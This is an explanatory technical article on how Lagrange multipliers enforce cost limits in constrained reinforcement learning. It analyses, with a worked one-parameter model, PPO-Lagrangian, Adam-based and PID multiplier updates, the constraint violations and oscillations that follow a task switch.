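# Lagrange multipliers and constraint violations when a reinforcement learning agent switches tasks

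## How a Lagrange multiplier enforces a cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts something harmful such as collisions, and sets a limit on it. A common way to enforce the limit is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that the training program raises while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers while the agent stays below it. Training arrives at a weight that suits one task. If the task changes while training continues, the old weight may be wrong for the new task, and the agent may exceed the limit until the weight adjusts. Proposed remedies control the weight better, carry it over or reset it when the task changes, set it for each task in advance, or rely on some other safeguard.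 Few studies have recorded the multiplier at a task change, so there is little evidence for choosing between these remedies.

### The constrained problem

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, dynamics (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit d. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Let J be a policy's average total reward and J_C its average total cost per episode, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The problem is to find the policy with the highest J among those with J_C ≤ d. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this framework as the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy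 can satisfy it and still exceed d in some episodes.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for cost from the reward is difficult because, according to Ray and colleagues, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty yields which level of safety. Too small a penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and too large a one may stop it from learning anything. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, add that the right weights depend on the reward function, which suggests problems when the reward changes. The alternative is to adjust the penalty during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for constrained agents, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until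 the car meets it.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, also called the dual variable. It enters the training objective through the Lagrangian:

J − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, reward minus λ times cost, since the term λd does not depend on the policy. Training looks for the policy that maximises the Lagrangian and the λ that minimises it, by alternating two updates:

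θ ← θ + η(∇J − λ∇J_C)

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, typically neural network weights, and η is the policy step size. The gradients ∇J and ∇J_C give the directions in parameter space that increase reward and cost fastest, so the first update moves the policy towards more reward and, with strength λ, away from cost. In the second update, α is the dual step size. For example, λ rises by 3α if the agent exceeds the cost limit by 3 units and falls by 3α if the agent is 3 units under it. The max with zero is the projection. Without it, a long stretch of safe behaviour would make λ negative, and the objective would then reward cost. The method is called primal-dual because it alternates between updating the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable).

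### The multiplier as a price

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office. Up to a point, driving faster lets it deliver more parcels, but it also bumps into things more often. At a speed that causes c bumps per shift, it makes 10 + 10c − c²/2 deliveries. Without a limit on bumps, the robot does best at 10 bumps and 60 deliveries per shift; beyond that, collisions waste more time than the extra speed saves. The office allows at most 4 bumps per shift.

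If each bump now subtracts λ deliveries from the robot's score, its best choice becomes c = 10 − λ, so a penalty of 6 brings it to exactly 4 bumps and 42 deliveries. This penalty is the optimal multiplier, λ*, the value at which the best policy just meets the limit. The update rule can find λ* without using the formula. Suppose λ starts at 0, α = 0.5, and the policy adapts fully between multiplier updates. The robot first makes 10 bumps, 6 too many, so λ rises to 3. It then makes 7 bumps, and λ rises to 4.5. At 5.5 bumps, λ rises to 5.25. Each update halves the remaining gap between λ and 6.

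λ* also has a meaning of its own. It is the slope of the best achievable reward against the limit, that is, what a slightly looser limit would be worth. *CLAUSE* (2025), which uses multipliers to budget the computing effort of a question-answering agent, states this for the constrained Markov decision process: as *CLAUSE* (2025) has it, the derivative of the optimal value with respect to a budget equals that budget's optimal multiplier. Economists and engineers call such a quantity a shadow price. The slope is exact only for small changes. If the office allowed a fifth bump, the robot would gain 5.5 deliveries, a little less than the 6 that λ* predicts.

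If the office allowed 12 bumps, the robot would make only 10 even without a penalty. The limit would not bind, so every update would push λ down until the projection held it at zero. λ therefore settles above zero only where the limit reduces the reward the agent can earn. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the general rule that an inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero, because relaxing it slightly gains nothing.

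With λ fixed at λ*, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one, at least in theory. Paternain and colleagues show that, for their version of the problem, the gap between the two can be made arbitrarily small if the policy's parametrisation is rich enough. Finding λ* is the hard part. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ, from 0.1 to 10, on each of eight simulated robot tasks to trace how return falls as cost falls. The best value depended strongly on the task, and even within a single task the slope of return against cost changed between cost limits. An agent that updates λ during training avoids that search, but it needs experience to learn how to set λ.

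### PPO-Lagrangian

The standard implementation, PPO-Lagrangian (PPO-Lag), adds the multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that improves the policy in small steps by clipping the incentive to move far from the previous policy. Ray and colleagues included PPO-Lag among their baselines, and the benchmark suite *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) plots other algorithms' episodic reward against PPO-Lag's.

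The *Lagrangian Methods* page in the documentation for OmniSafe, an open-source library, describes one round of training. The agent collects episodes with its current policy. The program averages their total costs to estimate J_C, then adjusts λ. Next it updates the policy, and then two learned models called critics, which predict future reward and future cost from a given state. The program uses the critics to estimate how much more reward and how much more cost followed each action than the policy would produce on average. The policy update uses the reward estimate minus λ times the cost estimate, all divided by 1 + λ.

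In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain two of these choices. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from causing destructively large policy changes. Reward and cost have separate critics because λ may change quickly, and each change would make a single critic trained on both combined out of date.

Cost therefore affects training in two ways. The measured episode cost determines how λ changes, and the cost critic's estimates determine which actions the policy learns to avoid. If λ has a good value but the cost critic is inaccurate, the penalty has the right weight but applies to the wrong actions.

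Implementations also depart from the textbook update. The code for *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), for example, passes the cost gap to Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. As long as the gap keeps the same sign, λ then changes by roughly the same amount per update whether the agent is slightly or far over the limit, whereas the textbook update changes λ in proportion to the violation. Comparisons of how fast two programs respond to a change of task therefore need to account for the update rule each one uses.

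### Four kinds of task switch

A task switch is a change in the reward, the dynamics, the cost function or the cost limit while training continues. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem so that each task has its own version of all four, but its experiments mainly change the reward and the dynamics. In one, a simulated running robot loses a leg and later gets it back, which changes the dynamics while the speed limit stays the same. In another, a robot arm closes a faucet, then pushes a button, then shuts a drawer. Each task has its own reward, and the arm must not tip a coffee mug in its way.

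In the delivery robot example, each kind of switch can change λ*. Before the switch, λ* is 6 and the robot makes 4 bumps per shift.

| What changes | New λ* | Cost per shift just after the switch | Cost per shift if λ stayed at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: each delivery counts double | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Dynamics: worn brakes double the bumps at every speed | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Cost function: only bumps into people count, one in four | 0 | 1 | about 2.1 |
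| Cost limit: 2 bumps instead of 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The last column assumes that the policy has had time to adapt fully to the new task at the old price.

Doubling the reward doubles λ*, even though the best permitted behaviour stays the same. More generally, Stooke and colleagues show that if the rewards grow by some factor, λ* must grow by the same factor. Excess cost builds up only after the switch, as the policy pursues the larger reward while λ is too low.

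With worn brakes, the robot is immediately over the limit, at 8 bumps, but λ* has fallen because each bump now gains the robot only half as much speed. The old multiplier is too high and would eventually make the robot move very slowly. So a violation burst, a temporary run of updates above the limit after a switch, is not enough to show that the multiplier was too low, because the policy may not have adjusted yet. With other numbers, a change in dynamics can raise λ* instead.

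In this example, changing the cost function means the robot no longer needs a penalty to stay within the limit, because the speed it would choose without one causes only 2.5 bumps into people. The λ left over from before the change then reduces deliveries without protecting anyone. Tightening the limit has the most direct effect, because the robot exceeds the new limit from the start and continues to do so until λ rises.

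### Violations on the way to the limit

Even without a task switch, a method can meet the limit at the end of training after exceeding it for much of the time before. With the basic update, this is almost unavoidable when λ starts too low, because λ rises only in updates where the measured cost exceeds the limit. In the first example above, the delivery robot's λ rose from 0 to 6 only because the robot exceeded its bump limit by 6 in the first round, 3 in the second, 1.5 in the third, and so on.

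Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs rely on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies will violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Their stricter goal is for the limit to hold at every update so far. PPO-Lag fell short of this on *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, where its cost stayed close to the limit but fluctuated too much to satisfy it consistently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, that existing Lagrangian methods frequently violate limits and oscillate, with the policy and multiplier repeatedly overshooting. They attribute both problems to sensitivity to parameter settings and a lag inherent in the methods.

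An evaluation of the final policy will miss all this. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, the average cost over the whole of training, and insist that it include the agent's actual experience rather than separate test runs. This is an improvement, but safe periods can offset dangerous ones in the average. If the limit is 4 and an agent incurs a cost of 8 for 100 updates, then 2 for 200 updates, its average is exactly 4. Total cost per task, the safety measure Coursey and colleagues use, has the same weakness.

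Gross violation avoids it by adding up only the excess:

Σ max(0, J_C − d), summed over all updates

For that agent the sum is 400, and later caution cannot reduce it. Stooke and colleagues use this sum as their cost measure, with undiscounted episode costs. It measures the total excess but not its timing, so it cannot distinguish a burst after each switch from a small, steady excess.

The violation rate as a function of time since the last switch shows when violations occur. For each delay after a switch, it is the share of all switches in a run for which the agent was in violation at that delay. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) plots such a curve for a simulated car merging into changing traffic, and also reports the average violation rate over the first 1,000 timesteps after a switch and over timesteps 3,000 to 5,000.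 That agent has no Lagrange multiplier, and a violation there means an unsafe state at a single timestep, so only the form of measurement applies here.

An experiment can show a burst of violations rise and fade after a switch only if the gap between switches is longer than the agent's recovery. In Tomashevskiy's main experiment, the traffic regime changes with probability one half at every timestep, so a 1,000-step window after one switch contains about 500 others, a problem he acknowledges. The unprotected agent's early and late violation rates were almost identical (0.0690 and 0.0698), as one would expect when every window is full of switches. Coursey and colleagues leave one or two million timesteps between switches.

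## What happens to the policy and the multiplier after a switch

In the first delivery robot example, the policy adapted fully between one multiplier update and the next. Real training changes the policy and the multiplier in small steps, and each step depends on the current value of the other. After a switch, cost can therefore rise for some time before λ changes much, and λ can keep rising past its new optimal value. A model with a single policy parameter shows both effects and their size. The model is an illustration, and its figures below come from solving its equations, not from a trained agent.

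### A model with one policy parameter

Let θ be a single number, and let the cost per episode equal θ. The return is

J = −(a/2)(θ − m)²

Without a limit, the agent would settle at a cost of m. The constant a determines how sharply the return falls on either side of m. The delivery robot's return of 10 + 10c − c²/2 deliveries equals 60 − ½(c − 10)², so it has this form with a = 1 and m = 10. The added 60 has no effect on training.

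At a price of λ per unit of cost, the best choice is θ = m − λ/a. That choice falls exactly on the cost limit d when

λ* = a(m − d)

For the robot this gives 10 − 4 = 6, as before. Doubling every reward raises λ* by doubling a. A reward that makes riskier behaviour more worthwhile raises λ* by raising m, and a stricter limit raises it by lowering d.

The two updates become:

θ ← θ + η(a(m − θ) − λ)

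λ ← max(0, λ + α(θ − d))

In the policy update, a(m − θ) is the return from one more unit of cost and λ is the penalty on that unit, so θ rises whenever the return exceeds the penalty. The multiplier update contains neither a nor m, so a new reward can affect λ only by first changing the cost.

Suppose a = 1, d = 1, η = 0.01 and α = 0.1, and the agent has settled on a task with m = 2. Its cost is 1, exactly at the limit, and λ is 1. The task then switches to one with m = 5, which raises λ* to 4. Additional cost now adds reward at a rate of 4 but is still penalized at a rate of 1, so the first policy update raises θ by 0.03. The first multiplier update leaves λ unchanged because the measured cost is still at the limit. Ten updates after the switch, cost is about 0.28 above the limit, while λ has risen only to about 1.14, still far below λ*.

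### Why policy and multiplier swing past their targets

To follow the pair further, treat the updates as continuous in time and let x = θ − d, the current violation. The policy moves at speed x′ = η(a(m − θ) − λ). Differentiating again gives x″ = −ηa·x′ − ηλ′, and the multiplier update gives λ′ = αx. Together these make

x″ + ηa·x′ + ηα·x = 0

which is also the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The spring is the multiplier, which pushes cost back towards the limit with stiffness ηα. The friction, ηa, comes from the curvature of the return: the closer θ gets to m, the less the agent gains by going further, whatever λ does.

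Without friction the pair would oscillate at a frequency of √(ηα) radians per update. The damping ratio, which determines how quickly the oscillations die out, is

ζ = (a/2)√(η/α)

When the damping ratio is below 1, the policy and multiplier overshoot their new resting point and oscillate around it. At 1 or above, they approach it without oscillating. The ratio is below 1 when the step-size ratio r = α/η exceeds a²/4. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) derives the same condition with one more constant, k, the cost added by each unit of θ. The threshold is then a²/(4k²), so a change in the dynamics or the cost function can by itself make a well-damped policy and multiplier oscillate.

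The comparison with a mechanical system is much older than constrained reinforcement learning. In *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), Platt and Barr proposed a neural network that solves constrained problems with an extra neuron for the multiplier, and combined the two equations of motion into that of a damped mass. They defined an energy, the sum of a kinetic term and the squared constraint violation, and showed that it falls as long as the damping is positive. For a quadratic objective with linear constraints, the damping is always positive and the method always converges. It may not converge without enough curvature. When Platt and Barr applied the basic method to a decoding problem with a linear objective, the oscillations never died out, and they had to add a quadratic penalty to provide damping.

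Curvature also differs between reinforcement learning tasks. In the model, the best return plotted against cost is a parabola, and *a* measures how much it bends. Spoor and colleagues traced such curves for real agents. On one navigation task, SafetyPointButton1, the slope was roughly constant, but on SafetyPointCircle1 the curve was steep up to a cost of about 20 and then nearly flat. The model would predict weak damping on the first task and much stronger damping around the bend on the second. Spoor and colleagues did not measure how quickly oscillations died out, so this prediction is untested. The curves show that a single value of *a* can describe only a small region of a task, and a large switch may carry the agent well outside that region.

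Stooke and colleagues observed such oscillation in a run on a single task, DoggoButton1, with a cost limit of 200. Cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. In the model, λ rises for as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks when cost comes back down to the limit, and by then it is too high. Engineers call a controller that acts on the running sum of past errors, as this one does, an integral controller. Stooke and colleagues recognised the quarter-cycle shift as typical of a badly tuned one.

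Delays in measuring cost make the oscillation worse. Baelde fitted this kind of linear model to a neural-network agent trained on a simple one-step task with soft actor-critic, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent's multiplier responded to the average cost of the last ten steps, and according to the fitted model, this averaging cut the damping ratio from 0.063 to 0.034.

PPO-Lag's division by 1 + λ protects the policy from a large multiplier, but it also slows the policy's response to the multiplier and reduces damping, at least if the policy takes plain gradient steps. Near λ = 4, it shrinks every policy step to a fifth of its size. In the model, this is equivalent to reducing η from 0.01 to 0.002, which lowers the damping ratio from about 0.16 to 0.07 when α = 0.1.

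### How much violation a switch must cause

Platt and Barr remarked that their equations need no reset when the problem changes. Given a new signal to decode, the network moves towards the new solution. Their guarantee concerns where the system ends up, but a safety constraint also matters during the transition, and the multiplier update limits how well the system can satisfy it then.

Define the net violation as the sum over updates of cost minus limit, with updates below the limit counted as negative. As long as the projection stays inactive, each update changes λ by exactly α(J_C − d). Adding up all the updates from the switch onwards, the intermediate values of λ cancel, which leaves

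Σ(J_C − d) = (λ_end − λ_start)/α

If training settles at the limit of the new task, λ_end is the new optimal multiplier, and therefore

net violation = (λ*_new − λ_start)/α

This identity also holds beyond the one-parameter model, for a neural network with millions of parameters, for any of the four kinds of switch, and for noisy cost measurements, provided that J_C stands for the cost as measured. An agent that carries a multiplier of 1 into a task that needs 4 must accumulate a net 3/α units of violation, because λ rises only through violation. Changing the policy's learning rate, its architecture or the quality of its cost critic can spread this amount over more or fewer updates but cannot reduce it. Reducing it requires a larger α, a better starting value for λ or a different update rule.

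The identity also applies when the multiplier is correct from the start. The net violation is zero, but the agent can still exceed the limit. Suppose λ is already 4 on the task with m = 5, and the policy begins one unit above the limit, perhaps because the dynamics have changed. The violation raises λ above 4, which makes the agent too cautious, and the later caution cancels the earlier excess in the sum. The gross violation is about 64 with α = 0.1 and about 65 with α = 0.01. Changing the multiplier's speed tenfold makes almost no difference because λ started at the correct value. Freezing λ at 4 would give a gross violation of 100, because the policy would drift back to the limit without the extra penalty from a higher λ.

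When the projection becomes active, it discards part of a downward step, so λ ends up higher than it would if the gaps were simply summed. The right-hand side of the identity is then an upper bound on net violation.

Gross violation depends on the oscillation as well. Consider an agent that starts exactly at the limit with λ too low. Its cost swings above the limit, then below, then above again, and in the model the area of each swing is a fixed fraction q of the one before:

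q = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²))

If A is the area of the first swing, the net violation is A(1 − q + q² − …) = A/(1 + q). The gross violation keeps only the swings above the limit, A(1 + q² + q⁴ + …) = A/(1 − q²). Dividing one by the other gives

gross violation = net violation/(1 − q)

When damping is strong, q is close to zero and the gross and net violations are nearly equal. As damping weakens, q approaches 1 and the gross violation can be many times the net.

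### A switch that raises the optimal multiplier

The switch from m = 2 to m = 5 requires λ to rise from 1 to 4. The table compares two dual step sizes, with η = 0.01 and carry-over (λ continues from its old value). All entries are continuous-time approximations.

| | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-size ratio r | 1 | 10 |
| Damping ratio ζ | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Highest cost above the limit | 1.64, after 121 updates | 0.76, after 45 updates |
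| λ first reaches 4 | after 242 updates | after 55 updates |
| Cost first returns to the limit | after 363 updates | after 101 updates |
| Highest value of λ | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Net violation | 300 | 30 |
| Gross violation | 358 | 76 |

With the larger step size, λ reaches its correct value at update 55, when cost is still 0.72 above the limit. Cost has only just begun to fall, and λ keeps rising until update 101, when it reaches 5.8. Cost then stays below the limit for roughly a hundred updates, by as much as 0.46, before rising above it again.

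Multiplying α by ten cuts the net violation to a tenth but the gross violation only to about a fifth. The gap widens as α increases further. At α = 0.4 the net violation is 7.5, a quarter of its value at 0.1, while the gross violation is still about 34.

The faster multiplier also does not make the oscillation die out sooner. In continuous time the swings shrink at a rate of ηa/2 per update, which does not depend on α, so they halve about every 139 updates with either step size. Platt and Barr reported that convergence actually takes longer once a stronger constraint has made the system oscillate. Baelde's exact formula for step-by-step updates also implies slower decay with a larger α. When the policy and the multiplier each respond to the other's previous value, the decay rate for this model is approximately η(a − α)/2, so the swings grow once α exceeds a. This correction to the continuous-time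 rate raises the gross violation at α = 0.1 from 76 to about 82, but it nearly vanishes if the program updates λ first and the policy uses the new value immediately.

A slow enough multiplier would avoid the oscillation but greatly increase the gross violation. With α = 0.0025 the damping ratio is exactly 1, λ rises to 4 without overshooting, and the gross violation equals the net violation, which is 1,200. That is more than three times the gross violation at α = 0.01 and almost sixteen times that at α = 0.1. This helps explain why practice departs from the slow multiplier that the convergence proofs assume. In August 2026 Baelde found that the multiplier's default learning rate was 117 times the policy's in two widely used code libraries and 167 times in a third. Baelde's explanation is that a slow multiplier leaves the constraint violated for a long time.

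These ratios do not show that the libraries' agents oscillate. As Baelde notes, all three programs update λ once per batch of experience but the policy many times, so the effective ratio is lower than the listed one. The threshold a²/4 also depends on the units of reward and cost, and the value of a differs between tasks.

### A switch that lowers the optimal multiplier

Now reverse the switch. The agent has settled on the task with m = 5, so λ is 4, and the task changes to m = 2, for which λ* is 1. An extra unit of cost is now worth 1 and has a price of 4. The agent responds by cutting its cost well below the limit. There is no violation at first, only a loss of reward. With α = 0.1, cost falls to 0.76 below the limit after 45 updates, and the return drops from −0.5, the best the limit allows, to about −1.5. With α = 0.01 it falls to 1.64 below the limit and the return to about −3.5. (Cost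 is then below zero, which a count of collisions could never be. The model depends only on m − d, so raising θ, d and m by the same amount removes the oddity without changing the curves.)

The OmniSafe user guide describes the same asymmetry for the initial value of λ. The agent may earn little reward if that value is too large, and may violate the constraint if it is too small. In the model, though, a multiplier that starts too high keeps falling while cost is below the limit, and it passes its new optimal value of 1 while cost is still low. By the time cost returns to the limit, λ would have fallen to λ* − q(λ_start − λ*), where q is the same fraction as before.

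For α = 0.01, q is 0.16 and λ falls to a low of about 0.5 after 363 updates. The projection never becomes active. The agent is then at the limit with λ too low, as in the earlier example, but λ has to rise by only half a unit. The later violations add up to a gross violation of about 58, compared with about 119 if λ had started at zero.

For α = 0.1, q is 0.60, and without the projection λ would fall to −0.8. Instead, λ reaches zero about 71 updates after the switch, with cost still 0.54 below the limit, and stays there. With no penalty on cost, θ climbs towards m = 2 and crosses the limit about 43 updates later, when cost equals 1 and λ equals 0. An agent whose multiplier was reset to zero at the switch would have started in this state, so from then on the two agents follow the same path, 114 updates apart. Each has a violation burst with a peak of about 0.25, a net violation of 10 and a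 gross violation of about 25. Carrying the multiplier over postpones the burst, and the agent gives up reward in the meantime.

The projection makes the burst smaller. If λ had been free to fall to −0.8, the later gross violation would have been about 46. Instead, λ stopped at zero, and the agent's next 11 or so units of slack below the limit did not lower it further. The net violation over the whole episode is about −41, below the identity's upper bound of −30.

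An experiment that counted violations only during the first 100 updates after this switch would find none and might conclude that carry-over was safe.

Net violation can be misleading on its own. With α = 0.01, switching from m = 2 to m = 5 produces a net violation of 300, and switching back after the agent has settled produces −300. Net violation over both switches is therefore zero, but gross violation is 358 + 58 = 416. These figures no longer apply if the task switches again before the agent has settled, because the oscillations left over from one switch run into the next.

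### Multipliers that move at a limited speed

Everything so far assumes the plain update, in which λ changes in proportion to the violation. The optimiser Adam instead keeps running averages of the gap between cost and limit and of the squared gap. It changes λ by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. When the gap is constant, this ratio is 1, so λ moves by the learning rate at each update.

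Safe-Policy-Optimization (SafePO), a second library from the group behind OmniSafe, updates λ using Adam with a learning rate of 0.035. It makes one update per epoch, which is one round of collecting experience and training on it. In its documentation's example, the cost limit is 25 and the measured cost is 50. A plain gradient update with the same learning rate would raise λ by 0.875, whereas Adam's first step raises it by about 0.035.

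OmniSafe lets the user choose the update rule for λ. Its guide gives the plain rule, but the source code passes the gap to the PyTorch optimiser named in the configuration, then sets λ to zero if it has become negative. Two experiments with the same reported library, algorithm and multiplier learning rate can therefore use different update rules. The code also accepts an optional upper bound on λ. If a switch raises λ* above that bound, the agent will stay above the constraint limit throughout the task.

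Suppose λ in the one-parameter model moves by exactly 0.035 per update, rising while cost is above the limit. Cost peaks 62 updates after the switch from m = 2 to m = 5, at 0.83 above the limit. λ takes about 86 updates to rise by 3 and reach 4, and cost is then still 0.74 above the limit. Cost returns to the limit after about 140 updates, by which time λ has risen to 5.9. The total violation in this first swing is about 77, compared with 48 for the plain update at α = 0.1.

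The two updates differ more when the switch is bigger. Under the plain update, a switch that requires λ to rise by 30 instead of 3 produces violations ten times as large, which raise λ ten times as fast, so recovery takes the same number of updates. If λ moves at a fixed speed, it needs about 860 updates to rise by 30, and cost builds up throughout. The identity for net violation also no longer holds, because a large violation raises λ no more than a small one does.

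The figure of 86 is a rough guide rather than a strict limit, because Adam's averages still contain gaps from before the switch. With PyTorch's default settings, which OmniSafe's code leaves unchanged, the average of squared gaps reaches back about 1,000 updates and the average of the gaps themselves only about 10. If the cost has been exactly at the limit for a long time and then jumps to a constant level above it, the average of squared gaps is still small. The steps therefore grow to between six and seven times the learning rate, and λ rises by 3 in about 15 updates. If recent gaps were instead typically ten times as large as the present one, λ's first steps are only about a tenth of the learning rate. A real agent's measured cost always fluctuates, so it won't stay exactly at the limit as in the first case. The figure of 86 fits best when the violation after the switch is about as large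 as the usual fluctuation before it.

Adam also reacts late when the violation changes sign. If cost crosses the limit at a steady rate, the average of recent gaps changes sign about nine updates later, and until then λ keeps moving in the wrong direction. Holding λ at zero does not clear this average, so after a long cautious period λ may stay at zero for several updates after cost has risen above the limit. This delay acts like the cost averaging in Baelde's agent and weakens the damping. How much it does so in practice is unknown, because that agent was tested with plain gradient steps, not Adam. For the same reason, the learning-rate ratios of 117 and 167 cannot simply be inserted into the condition r > a²/4 when Adam updates the multiplier.

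Each multiplier update also takes many environment steps. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO-Lag in OmniSafe with a multiplier learning rate of 0.035 and 20,000 environment steps per epoch. At one update per epoch, a multiplier that moved by 0.035 per update would need 86 updates, or about 1.7 million steps, to rise by 3. That is only 5% of their training runs, which lasted 35 million steps on a single task. Coursey and colleagues, however, switched tasks every one or two million steps. On that schedule, the multiplier would still be too low at the end of a one-million-step phase and would reach its new value only near the end of a two-million-step phase.

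## Keep one multiplier and control it better

Some researchers expect a good enough update rule to handle unannounced changes. Stooke and colleagues treat training as a system steered by a controller, with λ as the control input, the measured cost as the output, and the limit as the target. As the agent learns to earn more reward, the upward pressure on cost changes and the controller has to respond. Zhang and colleagues apply Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC) to the multiplier. Their method groups all unknown effects, including noise and changes in the policy, into a single disturbance, which the controller estimates and cancels. A task switch would then be another disturbance, larger and more sudden than most.

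With a single multiplier, nobody has to label the tasks or detect when one ends. However, in the original experiments on these rules, agents trained on only one task at a time. The results therefore show how a rule handles the start of training and drift within a task, but not a switch between tasks. The one-parameter model gives a first estimate of what happens at a switch.

### Adding two terms to the running sum

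The basic update is an integral controller, so apart from the projection, λ depends only on its starting value and the running sum of past gaps between cost and limit. If the delivery robot's gaps add up to 10, λ is the same whether the robot made 8 bumps in its latest shift or 1. Control engineers usually use PID control, which combines the integral term with a proportional term that depends on the present error and a derivative term that depends on how fast the error is changing.

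Stooke and colleagues compute λ from all three. After each new measurement of J_C, their program runs five lines:

1. Δ ← J_C − d
2. ∂ ← max(0, J_C − J_prev)
3. I ← max(0, I + Δ)
4. λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)
5. J_prev ← J_C

Line 1 computes the current violation, which is negative when cost is below the limit. Line 2 computes how much cost has risen since the last update and returns zero if it has fallen. This one-sided derivative resists increases in cost without hindering decreases. Line 3 adds the current violation to the running sum and applies the projection to the sum itself. Line 4 weights the three quantities by their gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, and line 5 stores the cost for the next update. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule reduces to the basic update, and K_I is the dual step size α.

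For example, suppose all three gains are 0.5 and the robot's limit is 4 bumps per shift. The running sum is 6, the last shift had 6 bumps, and the new one has 8. Then Δ is 4, ∂ is 2, I becomes 10, and λ is 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. The basic update would give 5. If the robot makes 3 bumps in the next shift, Δ is −1, ∂ is 0, I is 9, and λ drops to 4. The basic update would only lower it from 5 to 4.5.

Stooke and colleagues also show that dividing the policy objective by 1 + λ gives the reward gradient a weight of 1 − u and the cost gradient a weight of u, where u = λ/(1 + λ). Increasing λ from 0 to 1 raises the cost weight from 0 to 50%, but increasing λ from 4 to 5 raises it only from 80% to 83%. The same increase in λ therefore changes the policy update much less when λ is already high.

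### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in 2020 on Safety Gym tasks, in which simulated robots move around an arena and incur cost when they touch hazards. On DoggoButton1, which uses a four-legged robot, they compared K_P = 0 with K_P = 1 at K_I = 0.01, under cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The proportional term damped the oscillations in both cost and return.

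On DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, the basic update's cost swings became shorter and smaller as K_I increased over a wide range, and eventually disappeared. The one-parameter model also predicts shorter and smaller swings, but not that they die out sooner. Small enough swings, though, are invisible in a noisy training run. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations fell to the noise level for any K_I above 0.0001.

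Very large values of K_I reduced the return. To find out why, Stooke and colleagues raised K_I from 0.001 to 0.1 on DoggoButton1 without a proportional term. Cost then responded quickly, but the cost weight u swung between its extremes over the first 500 updates, so the agent alternated between learning almost nothing about reward and almost nothing about cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, u stayed relatively steady and the agent could learn from reward at every update.

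They repeated the sweep on DoggoButton1 and two simpler tasks, PointGoal1 and CarButton1, with four runs per setting. On every task, the proportional term lowered gross violation when K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the fast integral term dominated. In a separate comparison on DoggoButton1, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot and slowed the rise in cost as it approached the limit.

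Later single-task results also mostly favour PID control. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tabulates archived results for the 18 settings of the *HASARD* benchmark. At the end of training, agents with the basic update had a mean cost above the limit in 15 settings, by as much as 95%. Agents with a PID multiplier exceeded the limit in 9 settings, by at most 5%, and earned more reward than the basic agents in all 18.

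The results are worse when measured over the whole of training. Zhang and colleagues combined both rules with four reinforcement learning algorithms on two robot tasks, CarPush and RacecarGoal. PID had the lower violation rate in seven of the eight comparisons, but its rates still ranged from 45% to 73%. Users of PID would have to accept frequent violations even without a task switch.

### PID control at a task switch

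In the one-parameter model, adding the proportional term changes the equation for the violation x to

x″ + η(a + K_P)x′ + ηK_I·x = 0

The proportional gain adds friction, just as a more sharply curved return would. The damping ratio becomes

ζ = ((a + K_P)/2)√(η/K_I)

For the switch from m = 2 to m = 5 with K_I = 0.1, setting K_P = 1 doubles the damping ratio from 0.16 to 0.32. The swings now halve every 69 updates instead of every 139.

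Adding proportional and derivative terms does not change the net violation. Once the agent has settled on the new task, its cost equals the limit and no longer changes, so those two terms are zero and the integral term must equal λ*. The identity for net violation therefore still holds, with K_I in place of α and λ_start as the value of the integral term at the switch. At K_I = 0.1, a switch that raises λ* from 1 to 4 produces a net violation of 30 units, whatever the other two gains are. The proportional term can remove only the part of the gross violation that comes from oscillation. The table gives continuous-time approximations with η = 0.01.

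| K_P | K_I | λ_start | Highest cost above the limit | Net violation | Gross violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.76 | 30 | 76 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.63 | 30 | 46 |
| 5.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.35 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.13 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.38 | 7.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.21 | 10 | 15 |

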